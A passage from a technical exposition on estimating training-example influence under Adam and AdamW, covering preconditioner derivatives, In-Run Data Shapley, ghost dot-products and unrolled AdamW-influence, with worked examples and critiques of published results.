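Suppose that, late in training at the default settings, a weight has zero earlier momentum and its current gradient is 30 times the previous √v̂. In units where the previous √v̂ is 1, the new v̂ is 0.999 + 0.001 × 900 = 1.899, so the denominator grows by a factor of about 1.38. Since m̂ is 0.1 × 30 = 3, the weight moves by 3/1.38 = 2.18 times the learning rate. The first term of the derivative is 0.073 and the second is 0.034, so the second cancels about 47% of the first.

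The fraction cancelled rises quickly with the size of the spike, and at β₂ = 0.95 much smaller spikes are enough.

| Gradient relative to previous √v̂ | Cancelled at β₂ = 0.999 | Cancelled at β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 84% |
| 30 | 47% | 98% |
| 100 | 91% | over 99% |

Kingma and Ba describe the extreme case, in which the gradient was zero at every step before the current one. Late in training, the size of the step is then (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate, or about 3.16 times at the default settings. As at the first step, the gradient's magnitude cancels completely, so it does not affect the size of the step.

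The derivative is exact only for very small changes, and removing an example that helped cause the spike may be a large change. The next table compares the two estimates with the exact change in the weight, in multiples of the learning rate, for the 30-fold spike at β₂ = 0.999.

| Example's share of the spike | Exact change | Frozen preconditioner | Full derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
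| One third | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Two thirds | 1.22 | 1.45 | 0.76 |
| All | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1.15 |

The full derivative is closer to the true change than the frozen preconditioner only when the example supplies less than about half of the spike. If one example caused the whole spike, removing it makes the numerator zero, whatever the denominator is. The frozen preconditioner is then exactly right, while the full derivative gives only about half of the true change. Adding the second term can therefore make the estimate worse for the examples that a researcher would most want to find.

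Ding and colleagues' expansion around the previous denominator is also inaccurate for spikes. For the 30-fold spike, it gives a preconditioner of 0.55, but the true value is 0.73. Beyond about 45-fold, the preconditioner becomes negative, which would reverse the step. Dropping the correction, as they do, avoids this.

If the earlier momentum is not zero, the second term can exceed the first. Suppose β₂ = 0.95 and a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that Adam moves it by exactly the learning rate. If the next gradient is 4, m̂ rises to 1.3 and √v̂ rises to 1.32, so the weight moves by only 0.98 times the learning rate. An example that contributed the extra 3 has therefore reduced the step, even though its gradient has the same sign as the others. The frozen preconditioner gives the wrong sign for this example's effect on the weight.

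### The role of ε

The constant ε limits the denominator's response to the gradient. At the first step, keeping ε in the formula gives u = g/(|g| + ε), and the derivative is

du/dg = ε/(|g| + ε)²

When |g| is much larger than ε, this is almost zero, as before. When |g| equals ε, the second term cancels half of the first. When |g| is much smaller than ε, the denominator is almost constant, so u is close to g/ε and Adam behaves like SGD with a learning rate of η/ε. In that case, the frozen preconditioner is accurate even at the first step.

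At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, few weights are likely to be in this range. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama model with gradient clipping, which scales down the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds 1. A gradient of length 1 spread over a billion weights has a root-mean-square entry of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 3,000 times ε. (Clipping also makes each weight's gradient depend on all the others, and the derivative above has no term for this.)

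At these sizes, the position of ε matters. LESS prints ε inside the square root, which would give a weight with √v̂ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ a denominator of about 10⁻⁴, more than three times too large. Weights with smaller gradients would have nearly the same denominator, so a score computed from the formula as printed would be close to an SGD proxy for much of the model.

The second term is undefined for weights whose gradient has always been zero, such as those in the input embedding of a word that has not yet appeared in training. Both m̂ and √v̂ are then zero, and the formula divides zero by zero because one factor of √v̂ in the denominator has no ε added to it. Code should set the second term to zero for these weights.

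### Numerator and denominator from the same batch

The derivative describes an example's effect in one actual batch. Finding its typical effect over the many batches it could have joined requires the average step. The same batch affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so the average step is not the average numerator times the average of one over the denominator.

Nayak, White and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Stochastic Update Bias in Preconditioned Language Model Optimizers*, call the difference coupling bias. They also describe a second bias, which would remain even if the numerator and denominator came from different batches. If a denominator is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is 1, but the average of its reciprocal is 4/3. Noise in the denominator therefore makes the average step too large. Adam's own bias correction removes a third, separate bias.

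Coupling can reverse the average direction of a step. Suppose one batch in ten gives a weight a gradient of 10 and the others give −1, so the mean gradient is 0.1. The first step depends only on the gradient's sign, so the average of u is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The weight therefore rises on average, although lowering it would reduce the mean loss.

Late in training, the long averages weaken this effect. If the previous v̂ equals the mean squared gradient, 10.9, the current gradient adds 0.0030 to u on average when the denominator comes from a separate batch. When both come from the same batch, it adds 0.0029 at β₂ = 0.999, but −0.0024 at β₂ = 0.95. The rare batches lose part of their effect because they raise their own denominators, and at β₂ = 0.95 this reduction is large enough to change the sign. A preconditioner frozen at the previous v̂ would capture none of this reduction.

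Nayak, White and colleagues expect such effects to be small in AdamW when batches are large and the moving averages span many steps. They used β₂ = 0.95 for pretraining and 0.999 for fine-tuning, so coupling should matter more in their pretraining runs. To test this, they built a version of AdamW that computes the numerator and denominator from different parts of the batch and subtracts an estimate of the second bias. This version lowered the held-out loss from 4.836 to 4.687 when they pretrained a model with about 500 million parameters.

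This is weak evidence that the biases themselves matter, because the corrected run also used a 50% higher learning rate for most weights, and each result comes from a single run. In instruction tuning with the learning rate unchanged, separating the numerator and denominator raised the loss slightly, from 1.3467 to 1.3507. The researchers suggest that coupling can be useful because it restrains unusually large gradients, as in the spike example.

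Splitting the batch this way would also change what an influence score has to include. Removing an example used only for the numerator would leave the denominator unchanged, so the frozen preconditioner would be exact for that step. But the frozen preconditioner would give a score of zero to any example used only for the denominator, even though removing it would change the step.

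## Adding up step scores over a run, with first- and second-order terms

Most examples affect more than one step of training, so a score for the whole run has to combine several steps. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025) score each example at every step that used it and add up the scores. Their scoring rule comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among the players who produced it.

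### The Shapley value

Suppose that training on example C alone lowers the query loss by 10, training on D alone lowers it by 6, and training on both lowers it by 12, because what the model learns from them partly overlaps. An example's Shapley value is the further reduction it brings, averaged over every order in which the examples could be added. C brings 10 if it comes first and 12 − 6 = 6 if it comes second, so its value is 8. D brings 6 if it comes first and 12 − 10 = 2 if it comes second, so its value is 4.

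The two values add up to 12, the whole improvement. Leave-one-out would give C a score of 6 and D a score of 2, which leaves a third of the improvement unassigned.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- An example that never changes the result gets zero.
- Two examples that always have the same effect get equal values.
- If the result is a sum of two quantities, each example's value is the sum of its values for the two.
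- The values of all examples add up to the total result.

Researchers usually apply this to training data by retraining the model on many subsets of the data. The number of subsets doubles with every added example, so they can only sample them, and even that takes too much computation for a large model.

### In-Run Data Shapley under SGD

Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid retraining by treating each training step as a separate game whose players are the examples in that step's batch. The result for a subset S of the batch is the fall in query loss after a step that uses only S, starting from the weights that the run actually reached. An example's In-Run Data Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps. Their formulas use the change in loss, which makes helpful examples negative, although their experiments treat negative values as harmful. The signs below are positive for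 helpful examples.

A batch of 16 has 65,536 subsets, so computing the values exactly is still impractical. A Taylor expansion solves this. Write xᵢ for the gradient of example i. To first order, an SGD step lowers the query loss by a sum of one term per example, and each term is the same whichever other examples are present. The value is therefore

φᵢ = (η/B) ∇L·xᵢ

which is the TracIn score, calculated at every step instead of at a few checkpoints.

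The second-order expansion adds a curvature term, which contains a product xᵢᵀHxⱼ for every pair of examples in the batch. Here H is the Hessian of the query loss, not of the training loss. The Shapley value splits each pair's product equally between the two examples, which gives

φᵢ = (η/B) ∇L·xᵢ − (η²/2B²) xᵢᵀH Σⱼxⱼ

where the sum runs over the whole batch, including i. If two examples push the weights in the same direction and the loss curves upwards there, each makes the other less useful, and both lose value. Near-copies of an example therefore share the credit for what they teach.

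This isn't the second-order version of leave-one-out. Removing example i from the step removes the whole of its interaction with every other example, so its leave-one-out score is

(η/B) ∇L·xᵢ − (η²/B²) (xᵢᵀH Σⱼxⱼ − ½ xᵢᵀHxᵢ)

This score agrees with the Shapley value only to first order. In a large batch, its interaction term is nearly twice as large as the Shapley value's.

In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) tested both expansions on GPT-2 by comparing their predictions with the actual loss change for random subsets of a batch. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the typical error was under 5% for the first-order expansion and under 2% for the second-order one. At 10⁻⁴, it was under 10% and under 4%, respectively. In theory, errors should be smaller at the smaller learning rate, and the researchers attribute the opposite result to rounding errors in very small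 loss changes.

These figures are for SGD steps because the method defines the loss change for an SGD step, although the model was trained with AdamW. Adam's steps are much longer at the same learning rate η. Gradients were clipped to a length of 1 in training, so an SGD step on the clipped gradient would be at most η long. Ding and colleagues found that a typical weight moves by about 0.01η under Adam. If half of GPT-2's 124 million weights move at least that far, the whole step is at least 79η long. The first-order term grows in proportion to the step length and the curvature term grows with its square, so the expansions may be much less accurate for Adam.

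### What the total over a run measures

If the step values are exact, they add up to the total fall in query loss over the run. But an example's total does not equal the effect of removing it from the run, because every step starts from weights that all the data helped to produce.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 1, and the query loss is ½θ². Each of three training steps uses a different example with this same loss, at a learning rate of 0.5, so each step halves the weight. The query loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, then to 0.031 and then to 0.008. The in-run values of the three examples are these decreases, 0.375, 0.094 and 0.023. Skipping any one of the steps leaves the final weight at 0.25 instead of 0.125, which raises the final loss by 0.023. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out therefore gives all three examples the same score, but the in-run value of the first is 16 times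 that of the third.

The in-run values are more useful for studying when different kinds of data help. Wang, Mittal and colleagues tracked them while training GPT-2 on the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, with a mathematical text as the query. The values for general web pages were positive in the first few iterations, then became negative and later approached zero. Papers from the arXiv repository, many of them on mathematics, had by far the largest share of the total value.

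The method also needs the query examples before training starts. Wang, Song and colleagues point out that it therefore can't be used when a researcher chooses the query only after seeing how the model behaves. The researcher could approximate the calculation afterwards from saved checkpoints, but this would skip most steps.

### Scoring a batch without storing each gradient

Training normally computes only the batch's total gradient. Computing 16 separate gradients would take 16 backward passes, each working out derivatives layer by layer. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid these separate passes with what they call a ghost dot-product.

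In a linear layer, each example has an input vector a and an error vector b, which holds the derivatives of its loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The example's gradient for the layer's weight matrix has entries aⱼbₖ. The inner product of the query's gradient with that of example i is therefore

(a_q·aᵢ)(b_q·bᵢ)

For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, this replaces an inner product of 2.4 million terms with one of 768 terms and one of 3,072. An ordinary backward pass already produces all the vectors needed, and the query can go through the same pass as the batch. The code then leaves the query out of the gradient used for the weight update.

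In text, every token has its own a and b, so the inner product becomes a sum over all pairs of positions in the two texts. For texts of T tokens, computing it this way saves memory only if 2T² is less than the number of weights in the matrix. At GPT-2's context length of 1,024 tokens, 2T² is about 2.1 million, so for matrices with fewer weights it is better to form each example's gradient for that layer directly.

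The second-order score uses H multiplied by the batch's summed gradient. This vector is the same for every example, so one more backward pass is enough for the whole batch. In the researchers' timings, training ran at close to normal speed with first-order scores and took about twice as long with second-order scores. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately.

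### Adding Adam's preconditioner and momentum

With a frozen preconditioner, Adam's step is linear in the gradients again, so the same derivation works. The step can be written as −η(q + Σpᵢ), where

q = Pₜ β₁mₜ₋₁/(1 − β₁ᵗ)  and  pᵢ = (c₁/B) Pₜxᵢ

The vector q is the movement inherited from earlier batches, and pᵢ is example i's own part. (AdamW's weight decay adds λθₜ₋₁ to q.) The Shapley value of example i for this step is

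φᵢ = η ∇L·pᵢ − η² pᵢᵀHq − (η²/2) pᵢᵀH Σⱼpⱼ

The first term is the preconditioned inner product from the single-step estimate. The last is the interaction within the batch, as under SGD. The middle term is new and represents the interaction with inherited momentum. Its coefficient is twice that of the last term because momentum isn't a player in the game, so example i is assigned the whole interaction instead of half.

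The earlier examples A and B, treated as a batch of two late in training, illustrate the sizes of these terms. The gradient is (2, 0.1) for A and (0.5, 0.4) for B, the query gradient is (1, 1), √v̂ₜ is (2, 0.1) and mₜ₋₁ is (2, 0). We assume a learning rate of 0.1 and a query loss with a second derivative of 4 for each weight and no cross-derivative. Then q is (0.9, 0), p for A is (0.05, 0.05) and p for B is (0.0125, 0.2). The table gives each term in thousandths.

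| Term | A, SGD | B, SGD | A, Adam | B, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 105.00 | 45.00 | 10.00 | 21.25 |
| Interaction with momentum | none | none | −1.80 | −0.45 |
| Interaction within the batch | −25.25 | −7.25 | −0.31 | −1.02 |
| Value | 79.75 | 37.75 | 7.89 | 19.78 |

Under Adam, momentum reduces A's score more than the rest of the batch does. Momentum is already moving the first weight in the same direction as A, which makes A's contribution less useful. B acts mainly on the second weight, so momentum reduces its score only slightly.

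The momentum term can be much larger than this. If the batch gradient is steady and β₁ is 0.9, momentum supplies 90% of the step late in training, and its interaction with each example is 18 times as large as the interaction within the batch. A second-order score that only inserts the preconditioner into SGD's formula would omit most of the curvature effect.

With momentum, the values also no longer add up to the total fall in loss. In the example, the whole step lowers the query loss by 0.1015. With A and B removed, momentum alone would still lower it by 0.0738. The values of A and B add up to the difference, 0.0277, so 73% of the improvement belongs to neither.

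One could assign this remainder to the earlier examples that built up the momentum. To first order, an example used at step s would get credit at each later step t for a share (1 − β₁)β₁ᵗ⁻ˢ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) of its gradient, multiplied by that step's preconditioner and query gradient. This would require storing the example's gradient, or recomputing it at the old weights, for a few dozen steps.

### The Adam version of In-Run Data Shapley

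Ding and colleagues adapted the method to Adam, using only the first-order expansion of the query loss. They assume a fixed optimiser state, so every hypothetical step starts from the m and v values the real run had reached.

The current gradient still enters the denominator, so Ding and colleagues use the straight-line approximation around its previous value described earlier. Write A for √v̂ₜ₋₁ + ε, x for the example's gradient and h for the inherited part of m̂ₜ. Then

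1/(√v̂ₜ + ε) ≈ 1/A − c₂x²/(2A³)

Multiplying this by the numerator, h + c₁x, gives four terms:

h/A + c₁x/A − c₂hx²/(2A³) − c₁c₂x³/(2A³)

The derivation keeps the first two terms and drops the others as too small to matter. But the denominator's response appears only in the dropped terms, so the resulting score is the same as if the denominator had been frozen at its previous value from the start. The straight-line approximation therefore has no effect on the final formula.

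The previous value is also a slightly worse choice than the current one. If one example caused all of the earlier 30-fold gradient spike, the current value gives the exact movement of 2.18 times the learning rate, while the previous value gives 3 times. Code that uses the previous value also needs a special case for the first step, because v₀ = 0 leaves only ε in the denominator, which multiplies the score by 10⁸.

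### Checking the printed score

The March 2026 version of Ding and colleagues' paper still has a mistake in its main theorem, which gives the score of an example at one step as

−ηₜ ∇L·mₜ/(√vₜ + ε)

This is the estimated loss change from the entire Adam step. If mₜ comes from the whole batch, every example gets the same score. The appendix avoids this by calculating the numerator from one example's gradient, which gives the two-term formula above. But the first term, h/A, is the contribution of inherited momentum and is still the same for every example in the batch.

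This is the same inherited term as in LESS, and it conflicts with two of the conditions that define the Shapley value. An example with zero gradient should score zero, but its score is the momentum term. The scores should also add up to the first-order estimate for the whole step, which is 0.121 in the case of A and B. Momentum contributes 0.090 to each score, so A gets 0.100 and B gets 0.111, for a sum of 0.211. In a batch of 16, the sum would count momentum 16 times.

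The mistake is in the proof, which treats the effect of adding one example to a subset as the effect of the full step. With a fixed state and a frozen denominator, adding an example changes the step only through that example's gradient, so h/A cancels. The correct first-order score is therefore the second term alone.

The extra momentum term doesn't change the ranking within a batch, but it can change rankings over a run because it differs between batches. With a steady gradient, β₁ = 0.9 and a batch of 16, momentum's part of the step is 144 times as large as an average example's. Examples could then rank highly mainly because of when they appeared. The appendix gives an efficient way to compute the momentum term, which suggests that the experiments included it.

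The computation has a second problem. Ding and colleagues write that the standard ghost dot-product can compute their score once the score is linear in the gradient. With a preconditioner P, however, the inner product for a layer is a sum of terms Pⱼₖ a_qⱼ aᵢⱼ b_qₖ bᵢₖ. This sum factors into an inner product of inputs (a) and an inner product of errors (b) only if P is the product of a row factor and a column factor, which Adam's preconditioner generally is not.

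One can get round this by multiplying the query's gradient by P once, to get a matrix Q for the layer, and then computing aᵢᵀQbᵢ for each example, summed over tokens for text. This needs one extra matrix per layer, shared by the whole batch, and still avoids storing a gradient for each example.

### What the reported correlations measure

Ding and colleagues report several correlations for their score and for the SGD proxy, and they compare different things.

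| Pearson correlation | What was compared |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | Adam score and the loss change after one explicit Adam step |
| 0.84 | SGD proxy and the same loss changes |
| 0.74 | SGD proxy and true contributions, as stated in the introduction |
| 0.11 | SGD proxy and true contributions, as stated in the abstract and conclusion |
| 0.058 | Retraining-based values under SGD and under Adam |
| 0.98 | Ghost version of the Adam score and the version before simplification |
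| 0.75 | The same two versions, for 50 examples in the first ten steps |

The three values for the SGD proxy can't all describe the same experiment. Only 0.84 comes with a clear description, so it is the best available estimate of how well the proxy predicts one-step changes, and it is much higher than the 0.11 in the abstract. The lower values may come from other comparisons in the paper, such as between scores from separate SGD and Adam runs, or across learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. Across those learning rates, the Adam score's correlation stayed above 0.96, while the proxy's was lower and varied more.

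The 0.999 correlation is probably genuine, though the repeated momentum term could in principle have contributed to it. If the measured loss changes also included momentum, and the examples came from several steps, the scores and the loss changes would rise and fall together from batch to batch. But the SGD proxy contains no momentum and still reached 0.84 against the same reference, which would be unlikely if differences in momentum accounted for most of the variation.

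But even exact one-step values, like those in the three-step example above, may not match the effect of removing an example from the run. Ding and colleagues do not compare their scores with retraining.

The 0.058 figure involves retraining but neither of the fast scores. Repeating one set of estimates with new random subsets would show how much noise lowers this figure, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

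### Speed and memory

Ding and colleagues timed their method on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using one A100 GPU, batches of 16 and texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Method | Examples per second | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AdamW training | 92.41 | 5,179.0 |
| With ghost scores | 87.85 | 5,179.6 |
| With a separate Adam step for each example | 25.58 | 12,965.0 |

The ghost version keeps 95% of the normal speed and uses almost no extra memory. The separate steps need about 7,800 MB more, roughly the size of 16 copies of the gradient. These measurements support the claim that scoring during training is computationally practical. They don't show whether the code handles the preconditioner exactly, because an approximation that doesn't account for the factorisation problem could run just as fast.

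### Finding source texts and pruning data

Both research groups tested whether their scores could find the training text that a query was based on. They took a text from the training set, had a language model write versions that were less and less similar to it, and used each version as a query. The table gives the average rank of the original text, where 1 is best.

| Query | SGD score, GPT-2, out of 320,000 | SGD score, DistilGPT-2, out of 1,000 | Adam score, DistilGPT-2, out of 1,000 |
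|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 166 | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 150 | 7 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 193 | 97 |
| Similar topic | 146 | 233 | 69 |

Wang, Mittal and colleagues reported the GPT-2 results. Ding and colleagues reported the others, using a smaller model trained on about 350,000 tokens, and found that the Adam score did far better than the SGD score. But in the GPT-2 experiment, the SGD score ranked the original first among 320,000 texts even though the model was trained with AdamW. A mismatch between score and optimiser therefore can't by itself explain why the SGD score did so badly among 1,000 texts in the smaller model. Differences in model, data or implementation must also matter. Ding and colleagues do not say which optimiser trained the model behind their SGD scores.

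They then tested the scores for pruning, which means removing the least useful examples and retraining. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 5,000 film-review excerpts from SST-2, a benchmark for classifying text as positive or negative. The table shows accuracy on 872 held-out examples, averaged over three random seeds.

| Share removed | AdamW, lowest scores | AdamW, random | SGD, lowest scores | SGD, random |
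|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 71.2% | 67.6% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that SGD-based pruning is less reliable. But they retrained with AdamW when using Adam scores and with SGD when using SGD scores, so both the score and the training optimiser differ in the comparison. The SGD-trained models are worse even when examples are removed at random, without using the scores. Compared with random removal under the same optimiser, the SGD scores gained more (2.6 to 5.2 percentage points) than the Adam scores (0.4 to 1.7). The smallest of these gains, 0.35 points before rounding, is about three held-out examples.

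A fair test would prune once by the SGD score and once by an Adam score, retraining with AdamW each time. Wang, Mittal and colleagues ran the SGD half of this test on a much larger scale. They trained GPT-2 with AdamW on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, removed every text with a negative SGD score, and trained again. The second run needed about 25% fewer iterations to reach the same test loss, so the SGD proxy can be useful for pruning an AdamW run. They did not test an Adam score, so we don't know whether it would have done better.

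## Following a removed example through later AdamW steps

A one-step score leaves out most of an example's effect under Adam. Late in training at β₁ = 0.9, only 10% of an example's gradient is applied to the weights in the step that uses it. Momentum applies another 9% at the next step and 8.1% at the one after. If the preconditioner stays constant, 65% of the gradient has been applied after ten steps and 90% after 22. An example in the last batch has only the first 10% applied, so it moves the final weights about a ninth as far as an example with the same gradient used 21 steps earlier.

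A gradient affects the denominator for longer. The 30-fold gradient spike described earlier raised √v̂ from 1 to 1.38, which makes the next steps on that weight about 27% shorter. With β₂ = 0.999 and later gradients of ordinary size, steps are still 17% shorter 700 steps later.

The changed weights also alter the gradients of later batches, even though those batches contain the same examples. Estimating trajectory-specific leave-one-out requires carrying all of these effects to the end of the run, which is known as unrolling.

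### Unrolling SGD

Suppose that removing an example has shifted the weights by a small amount δₜ₋₁ before step t. The gradient of the next batch then changes by about Hₜδₜ₋₁, where Hₜ is the Hessian of that batch's loss. SGD subtracts ηₜ times the gradient, so after the step the shift is

δₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix. If the loss curves upwards and the learning rate is small, the shift shrinks, because both versions of the model move towards the same minimum. If the loss curves downwards, the shift grows.

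For an example removed at step s of a run with n steps, the influence score is

∇L(θₙ)·(I − ηₙHₙ) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) (ηₛ/B) ∇ℓ(z*; θₛ₋₁)

Hara and colleagues introduced this estimate in 2019, and Deng and colleagues call it SGD-influence. In the earlier three-step run with loss ½θ², H is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so each later step halves the shift. Skipping the first step leaves the weight 0.5 too high, and the two later steps reduce this to 0.125. Skipping the second or third step also ends in a shift of 0.125. Multiplying this shift by the final query gradient, which is also 0.125, gives all three examples a score of 0.0156. The true change in query loss is 0.0234 for each. The shifts are exact here, so the whole error comes from the first-order expansion of the query loss.

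Following every example forwards separately would take about as long as replaying the run for each one. But all examples in a batch share the same later steps, so it is cheaper to build up the product of matrices from the end of the run. Write Kₜ for the product of all factors after step t. Then Kₙ = I, and

Kₜ₋₁ = Kₜ (I − ηₜHₜ)

Wang, Song and colleagues use this backward recurrence to compute a vector (ηₜ/B) Kₜ∇ℓ(z) for each example, which estimates how removing the example would change the final weights. The score is the inner product of this vector and a query gradient. The vectors don't depend on the query, so a researcher can choose queries after training.

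### Tracking the weights and both moments

Removing an example changes Adam's m and v as well as the weights, and all three affect later updates. AdamW-influence, Deng and colleagues' AdamW version of the method, therefore tracks the first-order changes δθ, δm and δv.

As in the one-step calculation, it starts by reducing the batch gradient at the removal step. Let a be the example's gradient divided by B. Removing it lowers gₛ by a, which gives

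δmₛ = −(1 − β₁) a

δvₛ = −2(1 − β₂) gₛa

δθₛ = ηₛ (du/dg) a

where du/dg is the derivative of Adam's step from that calculation, and the products act on each weight separately. The exact change in v also includes +(1 − β₂)a². If the example supplied the weight's whole gradient, leaving out this term doubles the estimated change in v.

At every later step, the batch gradient changes only because the weights have changed, so δgₜ = Hₜδθₜ₋₁. Differentiating AdamW's update then gives

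δmₜ = β₁ δmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) δgₜ

δvₜ = β₂ δvₜ₋₁ + 2(1 − β₂) gₜ δgₜ

δθₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) δθₜ₋₁ − ηₜ Pₜδmₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) + ηₜ Sₜδvₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

Pₜ is the preconditioner, and Sₜ is a diagonal matrix whose entries, m̂ₜ/(2√v̂ₜ(√v̂ₜ + ε)²), measure how the step responds to v̂. Weight decay had no effect at the removal step, but it appears here because the two runs now have different weights.

Substituting the first two equations into the third lets us write the whole update as one matrix, Aₜ, multiplied by the stacked changes (δθₜ₋₁, δmₜ₋₁, δvₜ₋₁). The table gives the nine blocks of Aₜ, where Jₜ is the diagonal matrix of du/dg at step t and Gₜ is the diagonal matrix of gₜ.

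| Result | Multiplier of δθₜ₋₁ | Multiplier of δmₜ₋₁ | Multiplier of δvₜ₋₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| δθₜ | (1 − ηₜλ)I − ηₜJₜHₜ | −ηₜβ₁Pₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) | ηₜβ₂Sₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ) |
| δmₜ | (1 − β₁)Hₜ | β₁I | 0 |
| δvₜ | 2(1 − β₂)GₜHₜ | 0 | β₂I |

The second and third columns show how changes in the moments move the weights. The first column contains the effect of changed weights on later gradients.

Even with a frozen denominator, removing an example can have quite a different effect under AdamW than under SGD. Suppose that η/(√v̂ + ε) stays at 0.1 for some weight, the loss has a second derivative of 1, β₁ is 0.9, and an example contributes 1 to the batch gradient. SGD has a learning rate of 0.1, and training has run long enough for bias correction to be negligible. The table gives the shift in the weight, in thousandths, caused by removing the example.

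| Steps, counting the removal step | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 39 | 66 |
| 12 | 55 | 31 |
| 30 | 12 | 5 |
| 47 | −8 | 1 |

The shift under Adam peaks at the twelfth step and changes sign at about the thirty-sixth. The missing momentum first leaves the weight too high. Later gradients correct this, but the correction builds up its own momentum and overshoots. If training ended at step 47, both a one-step score and SGD-influence would give the wrong sign for the final effect.

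### Running the recurrence backwards

The changes at the end of the run are

Aₙ Aₙ₋₁ ⋯ Aₛ₊₁ (δθₛ, δmₛ, δvₛ)

with later steps on the left. The order matters because these matrices generally give a different product when multiplied the other way round. One intermediate line in Deng and colleagues' derivation puts the earlier step on the left, but their final recurrence has the correct order.

For one query, the calculation can start from the row vector rₙ = (∇L(θₙ), 0, 0) and work backwards with

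rₜ₋₁ = rₜAₜ

The two zeros are there because the query loss depends only on the final weights, so any difference left in m or v doesn't affect it. The score of an example removed at step s is the inner product of rₛ with the initial changes caused by its removal. Each backward step needs the product of the Hessian with one vector, which is practical to compute without storing the Hessian.

To handle any query, Deng and colleagues replace the row vector with a matrix Wₜ that has one row for each final weight. It starts as Wₙ = (I, 0, 0) and follows the same recurrence, Wₜ₋₁ = WₜAₜ. Multiplying Wₛ by an example's initial changes gives the estimated change in the final weights.

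### The curvature approximation and the cost

The matrix version needs the whole Hessian, so Deng and colleagues approximate it, as Wang, Song and colleagues did for SGD. For a batch with example gradients xᵢ, they use

Hₜ ≈ (1/B) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

They call this a generalised Gauss–Newton approximation, but when it uses the actual training labels, it is more precisely the empirical Fisher matrix. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw output has size 0.1, so the approximation gives a curvature of 0.01, but the true value is 0.09. The approximation is also never negative, so it can't represent places where the loss curves downwards and small differences grow.

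Tracking m and v makes W three times as wide as the equivalent matrix for SGD. This triples the working memory and computation per step, but the final vector for each example stays the same size. The size of W itself is a much bigger problem than the tripling. For GPT-2's 124 million weights, W would have about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ entries.

SGD-influence can reduce this with random projection, which replaces the weights with a smaller number of random combinations of them. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a different number, so the calculation needs per-weight information that mixing the weights would destroy. Deng and colleagues instead choose a random subset of weights, run the entire calculation on that subset, and average the scores over several subsets.

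The GPT-2 experiments used ten subsets of weights with a stated dimension of 512, and those on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 used ten with a dimension of 256. If these dimensions count weights across the whole model, the Llama scores use at most 2,560 of its roughly one billion weights. Averaging over the subsets reduces the noise from choosing so few weights, but each calculation still ignores feedback that passes through weights outside its subset.

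### Comparison with replayed training

Deng and colleagues compared both methods with trajectory-specific leave-one-out. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, continued GPT-2's pretraining on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned Llama on instructions. They also trained the image classifiers with SGD to see whether the advantage reversed. The table gives average Spearman correlations with the replayed results for some of their runs.

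| Model | Training optimiser | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | AdamW | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Multilayer perceptron | SGD | 10⁻³ | 0.047 | 0.707 |
| Convolutional network | AdamW | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| Convolutional network | SGD | 10⁻⁴ | 0.061 | 0.599 |
| GPT-2 | AdamW | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AdamW | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

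The reversal under SGD is good evidence that matching the optimiser matters, since a score that was simply better at ranking examples would have outperformed the other under both optimisers. It doesn't show that SGD-influence describes SGD better than AdamW-influence describes AdamW. At the same learning rate, Adam usually moves the weights much further, which makes any linear estimate less accurate.

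The comparison also doesn't show which part of the AdamW derivation helps most, because AdamW-influence adds the preconditioner, momentum and the denominator's response together. A simpler version that keeps momentum but freezes the preconditioner might do nearly as well, and it would need to track only δθ and δm.

The language-model results use 50 replayed examples per setting. For a single query, a correlation of 0.665 from 50 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.80. The published figures are more stable because they average over 256 queries, and repeated runs differed by only 0.01 to 0.02 in the two language-model settings in the table. The difference between the methods is therefore unlikely to be noise.

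However, the image classifiers trained for only 78 steps, GPT-2 for 48 and Llama for 64. The Llama schedule had 100 warm-up steps, so if it ran as described, the learning rate was still rising when training ended. Runs this short can't show how well the method tracks the long-lasting effects stored in v at β₂ = 0.999.

Deng and colleagues also used the scores to select data during training. At each step they scored each candidate in a batch by its estimated effect on the query loss a few steps later, and trained on the best ones. All the runs used AdamW, so the score changes between runs but the training optimiser does not, unlike in Ding and colleagues' pruning experiment. The table gives Llama's test perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) after training on selected examples from Tulu 3, an instruction-tuning dataset.

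| Training method | Share kept | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 50% | 1.886 | 2.029 |
| All weights | 80% | 1.933 | 2.055 |
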